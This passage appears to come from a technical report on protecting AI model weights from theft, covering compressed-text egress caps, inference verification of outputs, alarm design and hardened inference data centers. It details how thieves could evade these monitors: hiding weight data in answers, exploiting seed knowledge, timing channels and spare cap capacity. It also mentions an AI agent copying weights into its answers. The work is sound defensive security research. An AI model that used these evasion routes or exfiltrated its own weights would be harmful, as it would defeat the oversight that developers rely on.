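Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on real conversations in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Using Mistral-7B as the weak model, they compressed text from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, to 0.18 of its original size. They then sorted the conversations into ten topics and trained an adapter, a small file of extra weights, for each. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. Choosing the adapter automatically from the customer's prompt was almost as good,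 at 0.10. On WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, adapters improved the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10, while ordinary compression programs achieved only 0.36 to 0.49.

Compression varies widely between topics. In LMSYS-Chat, text about code had the worst result of the ten topics without an adapter, compressing to 0.28, but it compressed to 0.10 with one. A developer whose customers mostly run coding agents therefore needs the adapters more than a developer that sells a chatbot.

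Text can be compressed further if its exact wording doesn't have to be preserved. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the rewritten solutions compressed to 3.4% to 3.9% of the original size. This works for a customer who wants the answer to a problem, but not for one who needs an essay or a working program.

The paper's most extreme method sends single-bit answers instead of text. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its work. The questions don't have to cross the site boundary, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same ones.

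The researchers tested Haiku on problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. With ten bits from Opus, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of them on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, though the 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, which requires no data from Opus. On grade-school mathematics it solved 19 percent this way, compared with 23 percent with help from Opus, and on competition mathematics it did slightly better with its own answers. Opus was also given the correct solution before it replied, which a live service would not have. When the method failed, Haiku had often checked every step of a wrong approach or asked about irrelevant details.

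The blog post about this research converts the ratios into days, assuming that the weights and a day's text are equal in size. The same is true for the invented developer, so the two sets of figures should match, but the post rounds heavily.

| What crosses the boundary | Share of original size | Days if every region is compromised | Days in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
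| Text compressed with Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 5.6 | 5 |
| The same with topic adapters | 0.09 | 11 | 10 |
| Shortened and compressed text | 0.034 to 0.039 | 26 to 29 | 20 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 270 to 1,700 | 250 |

The post's 20-day estimate is lower than its own measurements imply, because it comes from doubling the figure above it. The 250-day estimate is too high because it assumes the method always works. If the method worked for 90 percent of answers and the rest left the site as compressed text at 0.09, the minimum would be about 90 days. The 11-day estimate for exact compression is the best one to plan with, because customers still get the text the model wrote.

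Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves can compress stolen weights much further than the versions companies normally serve, so developers have to set the cap for a smaller file. If the developer follows RAND's advice and assumes a tenth of the size, the 11 days fall to 27 hours when every region is compromised. When only one region is compromised, the theft takes 22 days.

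Compression takes little computing power. If one accelerator can decode 10,000 tokens a second with the weak model, the invented developer needs about 1,200 accelerators outside the boundary and at most as many inside, which together make up at most 1.5 percent of its fleet. Reliability is a harder problem. The two copies of the weak model have to make exactly the same predictions, and tiny rounding differences between machines can turn the rest of an answer into nonsense. Many earlier experiments missed this because they compressed and decompressed on one machine. The developer can use identical chips, software and batch sizes on both sides, or restart the compression at intervals so that an error ruins only one block. Rinberg and colleagues still consider the problem open.

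### Traffic that breaks the arithmetic

At the recent growth rate of Google's API, traffic would almost quadruple in a year. If the hypothetical developer's traffic grew that fast while its weights doubled in size each year, the minimum time to steal the weights through all regions at once would fall by nearly half annually. Opening new regions limits the traffic in each one but doesn't reduce the total. The 20-day estimate for a single region may also be optimistic for the largest companies. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated that a data center might send out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, with weights in the same range. At that ratio, an attacker could steal the model through one compromised site in about a day.

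**Images and video.** Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built network caps for a different purpose, to let a company show inspectors that its chips were not training new models (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). On a test system with four GPUs, text requests produced about 10 KB of traffic a second on average, while image generation reached about 700 KB a second during bursts. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute.

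An image of 1 MB is as large as about 750 text answers of 500 words, and a language model can't compress it the way it compresses text. One image per 750 answers would double the hypothetical developer's traffic before compression, and images would make up most of the traffic after compression. The developer can keep image generation outside the boundary by having the protected model write a description and a less valuable model draw the picture. This doesn't work if the protected model produces the images itself.

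A cap on outgoing data set at average traffic would cut customers off every busy afternoon, while one set at peak traffic would let a thief send out a lot of data at night, when demand is low. Rinberg suggests a limiter with a byte allowance that grows at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum and shrinks with every byte sent. Traffic can then exceed the average for an hour, but not for a whole day. A region that takes over from a failed neighbor needs a temporary increase, and the developer should decide in advance how large that can be.

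**Operations traffic.** Greenblatt expected the traffic that keeps servers running to be tiny, but its size depends on the design. If each of the 1,000 servers in a region reports 10 KB of monitoring data a second, the region sends out 864 GB a day, more than eight times the volume of its customers' text. The site therefore has to send out only summaries of its measurements. Memory dumps from crashed servers should never leave the site, since they may contain weights.

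**Software and model updates.** Updates travel inward, so they should not count toward the cap. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, loading a model exceeded the limit, and they suggested allowing infrequent bursts as one remedy. It is safer to count inbound and outbound traffic separately, because a thief could use an exception for large transfers to steal the weights. Ordinary internet protocols also send outbound acknowledgements for much of the data they receive, which can add up to tens of gigabytes for a 2 TB model. Delivering the model over a one-way link or on a physical drive avoids this. Regions should never fetch a new model from each other, because the sending region would need permission to exceed its cap.

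**Serving split between sites.** Some operators process prompts on one group of machines and generate the answers on another. The first group sends the second the model's working memory of the prompt, called the KV cache. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) cites a figure of about 70 KB per token for one DeepSeek model. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 20 KB as text but 700 MB as KV cache, so both groups have to be behind the same cap.

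Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and a service can reduce outbound traffic by discarding that reasoning or storing it inside the site. The draft SL5 standard suggests this, along with combining results before they leave the site. It also suggests letting the protected model write only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside then carry out.

### Setting the cap

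The invented developer could cap the data leaving one region at 15 GB a day. The region's 100 GB of daily text compresses to 9 GB, and the cap adds 4.5 GB for busy days and 1.5 GB for operations. If a thief can shrink the weights to 200 GB, stealing them takes at least 13 days from this region, or at least 16 hours from all 20 regions at once. If the developer didn't compress its text, it would need a cap of about 150 GB a day, and the theft would take 32 hours from one region or an hour and a half from all 20.

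The security team must detect and stop a theft within these times. Thirteen days is long enough to investigate an odd pattern and shut the region down, but sixteen hours is enough only if an alarm reaches someone with the authority to disconnect every region that night. An attack that begins on a Friday evening is a good test of the plan. The cap also does little to protect small files, since a 100 MB adapter could leave in about ten minutes without exceeding it.

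Greenblatt suggests lengthening these times by regularly reshuffling the model's weights. Many weights can change places without affecting the model's output, as long as the connected layers change to match. Pieces stolen on different days would then not fit together unless the thief worked out each new order. A thief with enough control of the servers could get around this by saving one complete copy inside the site and sending it out slowly, so the developer would also have to watch for unexplained large files.

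### Where the limiter sits and who can change it

The limiter belongs outside the servers it restricts, on the only cable that can carry data out, because an intruder who controls the servers also controls any limiter running on them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because it ran as software on the machines it was supposed to limit.

The simplest hardware limit is a slow line. An old 10-megabit Ethernet link carries at most 108 GB a day. The invented developer could use one as the outer limit and enforce the 15 GB cap with a separate device in front of it. If the device failed or an intruder reprogrammed it, stealing 200 GB would still take almost two days. Greenblatt also suggests splitting the cable's signal to several independent monitors, some with chips from unusual suppliers. The monitors would have a display in the building instead of an internet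 connection.

The cap works only if it covers every route out of the site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor covered the main network card and the connections inside each server, but they note that a complete monitor would also need to cover every other network card and the management network, which administrators use to repair servers remotely. The cap must also cover backup links and emergency modems. An intruder can also send data out through the timing of permitted messages. Greenblatt thought this channel could be kept negligible, provided that the computers operating the cable are also secure.

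Server administrators should not be able to raise the cap. A sensible rule would require two people from a separate team to change it on site, with a key or a switch, and would make every increase expire automatically. These restrictions slow the response to a sudden rise in demand, which is a reason to include enough headroom in the cap from the start.

Capping outbound data is harder in a rented cloud region. A developer that sells through several clouds, as Anthropic does, must set caps separately in each. In a shared data center, all customers' traffic leaves over the same cables, so the developer can usually cap only its own virtual network, using software that the cloud company runs and can change. That still helps against outside hackers. For a physical cap, the developer has to rent a separate hall with its own cables.

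### What should raise an alarm

A careful thief would leave customers' answers alone and use only the spare capacity under the cap, so no customer would notice. On an average day, the region in the example has 4.5 GB to spare. At that rate, stealing 200 GB would take 44 days from one region but just over two days from all 20.

The best way to detect stolen weights leaving a site is to compare the bytes that leave with the text that customers receive. The outer site has a count of the tokens it decoded and the bits they took. If 13 GB crossed the boundary and the answers and operational traffic account for only 10 GB, the other 3 GB needs an explanation. The developer should run this comparison for the whole fleet as well as each region, because a theft spread over 20 regions may look like noise in any one of them. The comparison would miss data hidden inside the answers, so the text needs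 checking as well.

Total volume is a better alarm trigger than momentary speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds and found that an attacker could send data between samples without setting off the speed alarm. Their second alarm, set to go off at more than 2 GB in an hour, would still have caught a large transfer. The developer should also investigate whenever the limiter restarts, its settings change, readings from two monitors differ or a region runs close to its cap at 4 a.m.

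### Testing the cap

SC-7(10) requires regular exfiltration tests but lets each organization choose how often to run them. The hypothetical developer could place a file of random numbers on a serving machine and have a test team try to get it out. The file has to be random because a repetitive one would compress to almost nothing and pass under the cap. The team should try every network connection the server has, including the management network, and record how much data got out before anyone reacted.

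It should then repeat the test with small pieces sent from hundreds of servers in several regions, since a system that catches one machine sending a lot of data may miss many small transfers. Another test is to give the team a stolen administrator account and see whether they can raise the cap.

Finally, the team should switch off the limiter's power. If data continues to flow, a thief can bypass the cap by cutting the power. If the data stops, the cap holds but the region goes offline, so the developer will want a second limiter, set to the same cap, ready to take over.

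## Checking that outgoing text carries no hidden weight data

An egress limit has to let customers' answers through. An intruder who controls a serving machine also controls the wording of those answers, and could in principle hide pieces of the weights in text that reads normally. Filters that look for strange text stop only careless attempts. Inference verification removes most of the remaining risk by recomputing a sample of the answers on separate machines to check that the model would have produced them.

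### How the check works

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a program called the sampler then picks one, partly at random. A starting value called the seed determines the sampler's random numbers. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the sampler should pick the same tokens again. An answer therefore passes the check only if it matches what that seed produces, however plausible the text is.

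*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025, revised March 2026) describes the system in detail.

1. A gateway between the serving machines and the internet records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code. It blocks any outgoing message that doesn't belong to a request.
2. A private random process selects some of these records. The serving machines can't predict which.
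3. A separate verification server runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and answer together, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
4. Using the seed, the server works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position. It then estimates how likely the token in the answer was under honest sampling.
5. The system combines these estimates by customer, machine or region, and the security team investigates large deviations.

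Checking an answer is typically three to five times as fast as writing it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all positions at once, whereas a model writes one token at a time. Using the recorded answer also keeps the comparison meaningful, because if the server wrote its own, one different token early on could change everything after it.

### Why honest machines disagree

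Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. On an accelerator, that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is processing. The differences are tiny and change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose "big" has a score of 7.312 after the sampler adds its random numbers, and "large" has 7.311. Rounding can reverse their order, so the verification server has to accept either word. If the answer contains a word with a score of 4.2, rounding is not a plausible explanation.

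In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly on recomputation. But they also cite a test in which one large model, set to always choose the top-scoring token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. Mixing hardware made checking harder on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the smallest misconfiguration they tested became more difficult to detect when they accepted results from two generations of NVIDIA GPU as honest.

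This variation limits what verification can detect, because a thief can also use any choice the server accepts from an honest machine. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry hidden data, and one with two can carry at most one bit. Adding up these amounts over all positions gives an upper limit on the hidden data in the answer, whatever method the thief uses.

### The measured limit

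The 2025 paper reports tests on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two Llama and two Qwen, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification limited the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. That maximum is about 16 bits per token, enough to pick any token in the vocabulary, so the limit is about 0.08 bits per token. Hidden theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long as at the maximum rate.

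The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, for this result, but the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The charts plot the rate in percent, which supports the introduction's figure. The rate is per token, so even at one in 10,000, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a token that the system marks as dangerous.

The limit cautiously assumes that the thief knows the seed and that an outside accomplice can reproduce the model's probabilities. The researchers derive a tighter limit for the case where the accomplice can't learn the seed and each random number depends on the text so far. With a choice of two tokens at 2 percent of positions, this tighter limit is about 0.02 bits per token, although the researchers call their model of the variation very simplified.

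The limit is also optimistic because the researchers measured it on ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that an attacker who also controls the prompts can cut the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold. Even with ordinary prompts, Kezins measured only about a 146-fold slowdown for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proposed remedy is to adjust the tolerance at each token to the model's uncertainty about that token. Until somebody has tested this remedy, developers should plan for a 60-fold slowdown.

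### Does the gain multiply with an egress limit?

Consider a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day, at two bytes per token, with every serving machine compromised. The tighter egress limit in the table assumes the developer compresses the text to 9 percent of its size, the best exact compression in the previous section.

| Protection | Most a thief can send per token | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
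| Egress limit at the size of the plain text | 16 bits | 1 day |
| Egress limit at the size of the compressed text | 1.4 bits | 11 days |
| Verification | 0.08 bits | 200 days |
| Verification and the tighter egress limit | 0.08 bits | 200 days |

The gains from compression and verification do not multiply, so it is wrong to multiply 11 by 200 and get about six years. Compression makes each token smaller in transit without reducing the number of tokens, and verification limits what each token can hide. The gain from verification does multiply if the thief controls fewer tokens, so a thief in one of 20 equal regions would need 4,000 days.

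For the invented developer, whose weights and daily text are both twice as large, the minimum is also 200 days. If a thief can shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, the minimum falls to 20 days, compared with 27 hours when an egress limit is the only defence. At Kezins's lowest figure, it is six days.

The egress limit is still necessary because verification doesn't stop anything from leaving. The 2025 paper distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft finishes before people can react, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. Verification forces a thief who wants to stay hidden to send data slowly. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can ignore it and send as much as possible before the developer shuts the service down. If the shutdown takes an hour, about 42 GB can leave in the example without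 compression, but only about 4 GB under the tighter limit.

### Raising an alarm without raising it every day

If the hypothetical developer checked 1 percent of its trillion daily tokens at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, it would get a million false flags a day. The 2025 paper deliberately leaves open how to combine such flags into an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models. It raised a false alarm in 98 to 100 percent of sequences of 250 honest answers. They also found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, so counting answers with mismatches works badly too.

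Their alternative accumulates evidence across answers. The developer first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes, and the monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer, the monitor raises the score if large mismatches are more common than the honest rate allows, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. It triggers an alarm if the score reaches 200. The chance of ever triggering a false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and serving system stay the same.

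The monitor always detected a thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could keep the output much closer to honest variation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor detected none of these leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would lose nearly 4 GB a day, and a thief would need about 53 days to collect a 200 GB version of the weights. The researchers set the honest rates from only 125 answers per model, so they had to leave a wide margin. A large developer could use millions of answers and might catch slower leaks.

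The baseline measurements have to come from a period when nobody had compromised the servers. They go out of date whenever the developer changes its serving software, so each update requires new measurements.

### Removing the variation

If serving were perfectly repeatable, the verification server could reject every mismatch. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have modes meant to make serving repeatable, but *Vosti* (2026) reports that both still produced mismatches when the researchers varied how the programs divided and reused work. These modes are also slow, taking 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token in measurements by Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026).

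Their own system took only 4 to 17 percent longer, because it keeps the fast routines and holds constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on other customers' requests. On models of up to 70 billion parameters, the probabilities of its answers also matched exactly when the researchers recomputed them afterwards, as a verification server does. The invented developer would need about 6,400 more accelerators for a 4 percent slowdown and about 27,000 more for a 17 percent slowdown.

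The verification server can reproduce outputs exactly only if it uses the same type of chip, software and settings as the serving machines. A flaw in the shared software could then give an intruder access to both. A developer that wants an independent verification server, with different chips and simpler code, has to accept some variation between the outputs.

### What checking costs

If the invented developer's 160,000 accelerators generated answers full time, and checking answers were three to five times as fast as generating them, checking would need the following:

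| Share of answers checked | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.05 percent | 16 (one replica) |
| 1 percent | 320 to 530 |
| 10 percent | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| All | 32,000 to 53,000 |

Long prompts make verification take more compute, because the verification server has to process them again in full. If prompts took up half of the fleet's work, checking 1 percent would need about 1,000 accelerators. Services also save work by keeping results from earlier turns of a conversation, but a verification server shouldn't trust results saved by a suspect machine. It can reduce the extra work by checking a whole conversation in one pass.

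One replica may be enough to catch a crude theft. It could check at least 600,000 answers of 500 tokens a day. If a thief altered 1 percent of all answers, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including an altered one, and the replica could check that many in about a minute. A thief who altered one answer in a million would be much harder to find, but could send at most 2 MB a day. Finding a single compromised replica would take two to six hours, because each of the 10,000 replicas would have about 60 answers checked per day and an alarm requires 6 to 14 checked answers.

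Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted server with its own copy of the weights, but they are far too slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running and proving a single inference with a 70-billion-parameter model took 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor and did not require the weights.

### Anthropic's prototype and other uses

Anthropic began work on this in April 2026 as one of two "moonshot" projects meant to prepare the company for the world's best-resourced attackers. In October, it reported having a prototype that works on production traffic and tests whether a particular set of weights produced each output. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one extremely rare and harmless integrity fault. It also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification",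 because the old name suggested a narrower approach than necessary.

A signature shows that nobody changed the text after the signing machine sent it, but a compromised server can sign altered text. Signing therefore protects the records that verification depends on, while recomputing tests the server itself. Anthropic's prototype shows that verification can run on a live service. However, Anthropic gave no figures for the share of traffic it checks, the number of false alarms or the smallest leak it could detect, so the prototype doesn't show how well verification stops theft.

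Verification also finds ordinary faults, which may be the stronger reason to use it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. They released their method as an add-on for vLLM and used it to spot-check outside companies that serve an open Llama model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a related check for agreements on the use of AI computing power, where neither side trusts the other's hardware.

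### What verification misses

The 0.5 percent limit holds only if the verification server and the log can be trusted, the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and nobody can manipulate the seeds. Customers therefore shouldn't be able to choose their own seeds. The verification server also holds a full copy of the weights, so it belongs in the inventory and needs its own egress limit. That limit can be very tight because the server needs to send little more than its verdicts.

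Many services speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more room to hide data in the output. The 2025 paper discusses this but tests only ordinary generation.

Verification checks the content of answers, so it misses data hidden in their timing and anything that leaves through management networks, backups or a stolen disk. It also does little to protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who already has the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. The serving program should therefore erase the key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights.

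Finally, the check can't detect a model that discloses weights as its normal behavior, because the trusted copy would produce the same text. An AI agent that can open a weight file could copy parts of it into an answer, and the verification server, given the same file contents as input, would not flag the answer. Keeping agents off machines where they can read the weights protects against this.

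## Serving the strongest models from a few hardened data centers

Egress limits and inference verification have to work in all 20 of the hypothetical developer's regions, where cloud companies own the buildings and most of the cables. The developer could instead serve its most dangerous models from two or three purpose-built sites. Customers would still connect from anywhere, but only text would pass in and out, through a narrow interface that the developer controls.

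Developers were already removing weights from more exposed places. In 2025, Thiergart observed that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to reduce this until only data centers held weights. The few-sites proposal would also remove them from most data centers.

### RAND's secure inference data center

In 2024, RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would need further research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organizations could now build a facility for this with proven technologies. The narrow purpose of the secure inference data center (SIDC), which only runs trained models, probably explains much of the change. RAND keeps only the functions that inference needs instead of trying to secure an ordinary cloud region.

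The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions and uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. The protocols that move data between partitions are formally verified, which means they have mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The software stays fixed, the site has few connections, and the operator restricts physical access. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so "proven" describes only the components, not a working site.

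RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". Slides by Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, illustrate such a process. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, set out to protect an AI data center from a nation-state. They started with the losses its owner could not accept, whereas security teams usually start with a list of attacks. They listed every step the site had to perform, cut unnecessary steps and features, specified how each remaining part must behave, and repeated this in more detail. They made the following choices.

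| Topic | Decision |
|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, for users who can tolerate delay |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs |
| People | As few on site as possible |

Comer and Young see limited upside in adding controls to general-purpose systems, which is the usual approach. The owner of an ordinary server has to block thousands of functions, and an attacker needs only one that the owner missed. A special-purpose machine lacks most of those functions.

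The draft SL5 standard is the most detailed public guide to securing the building itself. Thiergart and colleagues base it on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle sensitive intelligence. Under the standard, every entrance has a vestibule that stops people from following an authorized person in. Shielded racks and conditioned power keep radio emissions and power use from revealing what the machines are computing.

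Blocking such emissions completely may not be necessary. A hidden channel that carries 5 kilobits a second would need about ten years to leak a 200 GB version of the weights, but at a megabit a second it would need less than three weeks. Nobody outside the chip companies knows well which rate is closer to what current accelerators would allow. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the US think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, and its secret designs make independent study difficult.

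### What a data diode does and doesn't stop

A typical data diode is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An intruder can't use software to reverse the flow of data, because the diode has no hardware for sending it the other way.

But most network protocols expect replies, so a diode needs software on both sides to make up for the missing ones. *XD Bridge ST in the Real World*, a product page from the diode vendor Owl Cyber Defense, describes the usual arrangement, in which an adapter on the less trusted side ends the user's connection and only inspected content crosses the diode. The two networks never share a session, so nobody outside can send commands through the diode interactively.

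A service that answers questions needs data to travel both ways, so it needs at least two diodes, one inward and one outward. Pieces of the weights could still leave hidden in answers, because a diode doesn't inspect what it passes. But the inward diode blocks the return traffic that normally accompanies incoming data, such as acknowledgements and error messages. All data leaving over the network must then use a single exit, which is much easier to cap and inspect.

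### One request in and its answer out

Suppose an emergency agency asks the hypothetical developer's strongest model to compare flood evacuation routes. The developer could combine RAND's components as follows.

1. The agency's computer sends the request to a gateway outside the site. The gateway checks the account, ends the connection and copies the text into a simple message with a number and a fixed format.
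2. The message crosses the inward diode. The gateway can't find out whether it arrived, so it sends every message twice, with extra data for correcting errors.
3. An intake partition checks the format and length and discards anything unusual. It holds no weights.
4. The model partition receives the text and writes the answer. It has no connection to the outside, and its only way to send anything is to hand text to the exit partition.
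5. The exit partition confirms that the answer belongs to an open request and compresses it. It then counts the bytes against the egress limit and keeps a record for inference verification.
6. The answer crosses the outward diode. The gateway matches its number to the request, decompresses it and delivers it to the agency.

If an attacker uses a malicious request to take over the model partition, they can read the weights there but can send them out only as text, and no faster than the exit partition allows. To get around these limits, they would have to take over the exit partition too, so that partition should run very little software.

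The requirements for the intake partition are harder to meet. Thiergart and colleagues require data from outside to stay in a waiting area until automated screening and a human reviewer have cleared it. That could work for an agency that sends 200 requests a day, but the invented developer's public service writes about two billion 500-token answers a day, so human reviewers could look at almost none of its requests. Automated screening alone is weak, since the draft standard describes reliable detection of adversarial content as an unsolved research problem.

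### How far proofs can reach

Testing shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs somebody tried. A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property the engineers wrote down. For the exit partition, that property might be "no message leaves without a matching request".

The best precedent is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the program that controls what all other programs on a machine can do). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), seL4's computer-checked proofs cover the finished binary code, the enforcement of access rules and the separation of information between programs. A partitioned data center needs these same guarantees. Such proofs have eliminated whole classes of bugs, but only in small components.

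Inference software is large and changes constantly. It processes many customers' requests together and reuses saved results for speed, and each of these optimizations makes it harder to prove that the software behaves as intended. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that recently began trying to build inference software with computer-checked guarantees. The British research agency ARIA funds the project on the theory that AI can now do much of the laborious work of writing proofs. An untrusted AI system can do this work safely because a separate program checks the result.

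Until a project like Keystone succeeds, a hardened site will probably have unverified software next to the weights and formally verified software around it. Verifying the surrounding parts is sensible because they can be small. But a proof about the exit partition doesn't rule out a faulty chip, radio emissions or a guard who takes bribes. In the rankings that Gekker and colleagues collected, experts put formal verification ninth in importance, five places below confidential computing, which developers can already buy.

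### Anthropic's change of view

Anthropic has tried a version of this on its own work. In April 2026 it began a project on isolated networks, one of its two "moonshots" along with inference verification. In May it moved the project's first deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on general security improvements. That month it also expressed doubts about isolated networks for the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Those doubts came from initial discussions, and it continued the project to reach a better-informed view.

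In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built its prototype environments and studied which systems would take longest to adapt to an air gap (no connection to outside networks). It had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

The prototype left out physical security. Anthropic focused on measuring lost productivity and chose other work over matching physical controls. The experiment therefore shows whether Anthropic's staff can work behind an air gap, but it gives little evidence about whether the building would keep out an intelligence service, as a SIDC must. Anthropic has since added goals for data center physical security and for the security of its computing platform, because it is building more data centers of its own.

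The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because isolation burdens researchers more than people who only send and receive text. "Isolated environments" could also mean anything from a separate network in an existing data center to something like a SIDC, and Anthropic has not said which models or customers it has in mind.

Timing is a reason to choose the more modest version. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies have to plan secure buildings and chips years in advance. If both are right, the first isolated systems for such a model will have to go into existing buildings. IAPS says that adding security later is usually harder and more expensive than building it in, and that some features must be included from the start.

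A developer that wants to build now also has no finished standard to follow. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson responds to the US government's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. So far, the draft proposes only basic recommendations.

### What a few sites would cost

**Spare capacity** is the largest cost for a commercial service. If one of 20 equal regions fails, each of the other 19 has to take on about 5 percent more work, but if one of three equal sites fails, each of the other two has to take on 50 percent more. The table shows what the hypothetical developer would need to keep 160,000 accelerators available after losing any one site, assuming each accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

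| Equal sites | Accelerators per site | Total | Spare | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,400 | 168,000 | 5% | 13 MW |
| 5 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 60 MW |
| 3 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 50% | 120 MW |
| 2 | 160,000 | 320,000 | 100% | 240 MW |

Moving from 20 regions to three sites would take about 72,000 more accelerators, which would cost $1.25 billion a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. Some of the spare machines could do work that can stop at short notice, such as testing new models, provided the work can happen inside the site. Larger sites also smooth out demand, because one site can serve customers in Asia while those in Europe are asleep.

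If only a tenth of the demand is for the protected model, each of the three sites would need 8,000 accelerators and 12 megawatts, about as much as one of the original regions. A developer can also leave out the spare capacity and accept intermittent service, as Comer and Young do. That choice suits some of RAND's recommended uses better than others. An intelligence analyst can often wait a day, but an emergency agency may need the model on the same day that a storm has cut the site's power.

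**Power and chips.** Few places can supply 120 megawatts at short notice. IAPS expects energy shortages and permitting to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. A developer that insists on building in a safe country may therefore have to wait for electricity. The new sites also draw on the same limited supply of chips as training and ordinary service.

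Distance adds little delay. Light takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through optical fiber and back, and real cables take detours, so 150 milliseconds is a fair estimate. That adds 1.5 percent to the wait for an answer that takes ten seconds to write. The exit partition causes a more noticeable delay if it holds each answer until it is complete, because the customer sees nothing for ten seconds instead of reading along. The developer can shorten this delay by releasing text in blocks, though the text then compresses less well.

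**Tools and internet access.** Many products now let the model search the web or run programs, and each call to a tool outside the site requires a round trip. For an AI agent that makes 200 such calls in a row, distance adds 30 seconds. If the site exchanges messages only every five minutes, the same task takes almost 17 hours. The developer could host some tools inside the site, such as a document library or a separate set of machines for running code, but not the live internet. Web pages returned as tool results also need the same screening as customers' requests, because attackers can write them too.

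**Data residency.** Some customers have to keep their data in a particular country or region. If customers in three jurisdictions require this, and each jurisdiction needs a second site in case the first fails, the developer needs six sites instead of three. Gekker and colleagues see residency rules as a reason to run models on customers' own servers instead, using confidential computing.

**Updates.** Software that rarely changes is safer partly because the developer can examine it thoroughly before installing it. But if engineers make ordinary serving software 3 percent faster every month and the hardened sites receive updates twice a year, those sites will run software about 8 percent slower than the latest version, on average. Urgent security fixes are a bigger worry. Isolation keeps most attackers away from a known flaw, but they can still reach a flaw in the code that reads outside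 requests, so the developer needs a tested way to replace that code quickly.

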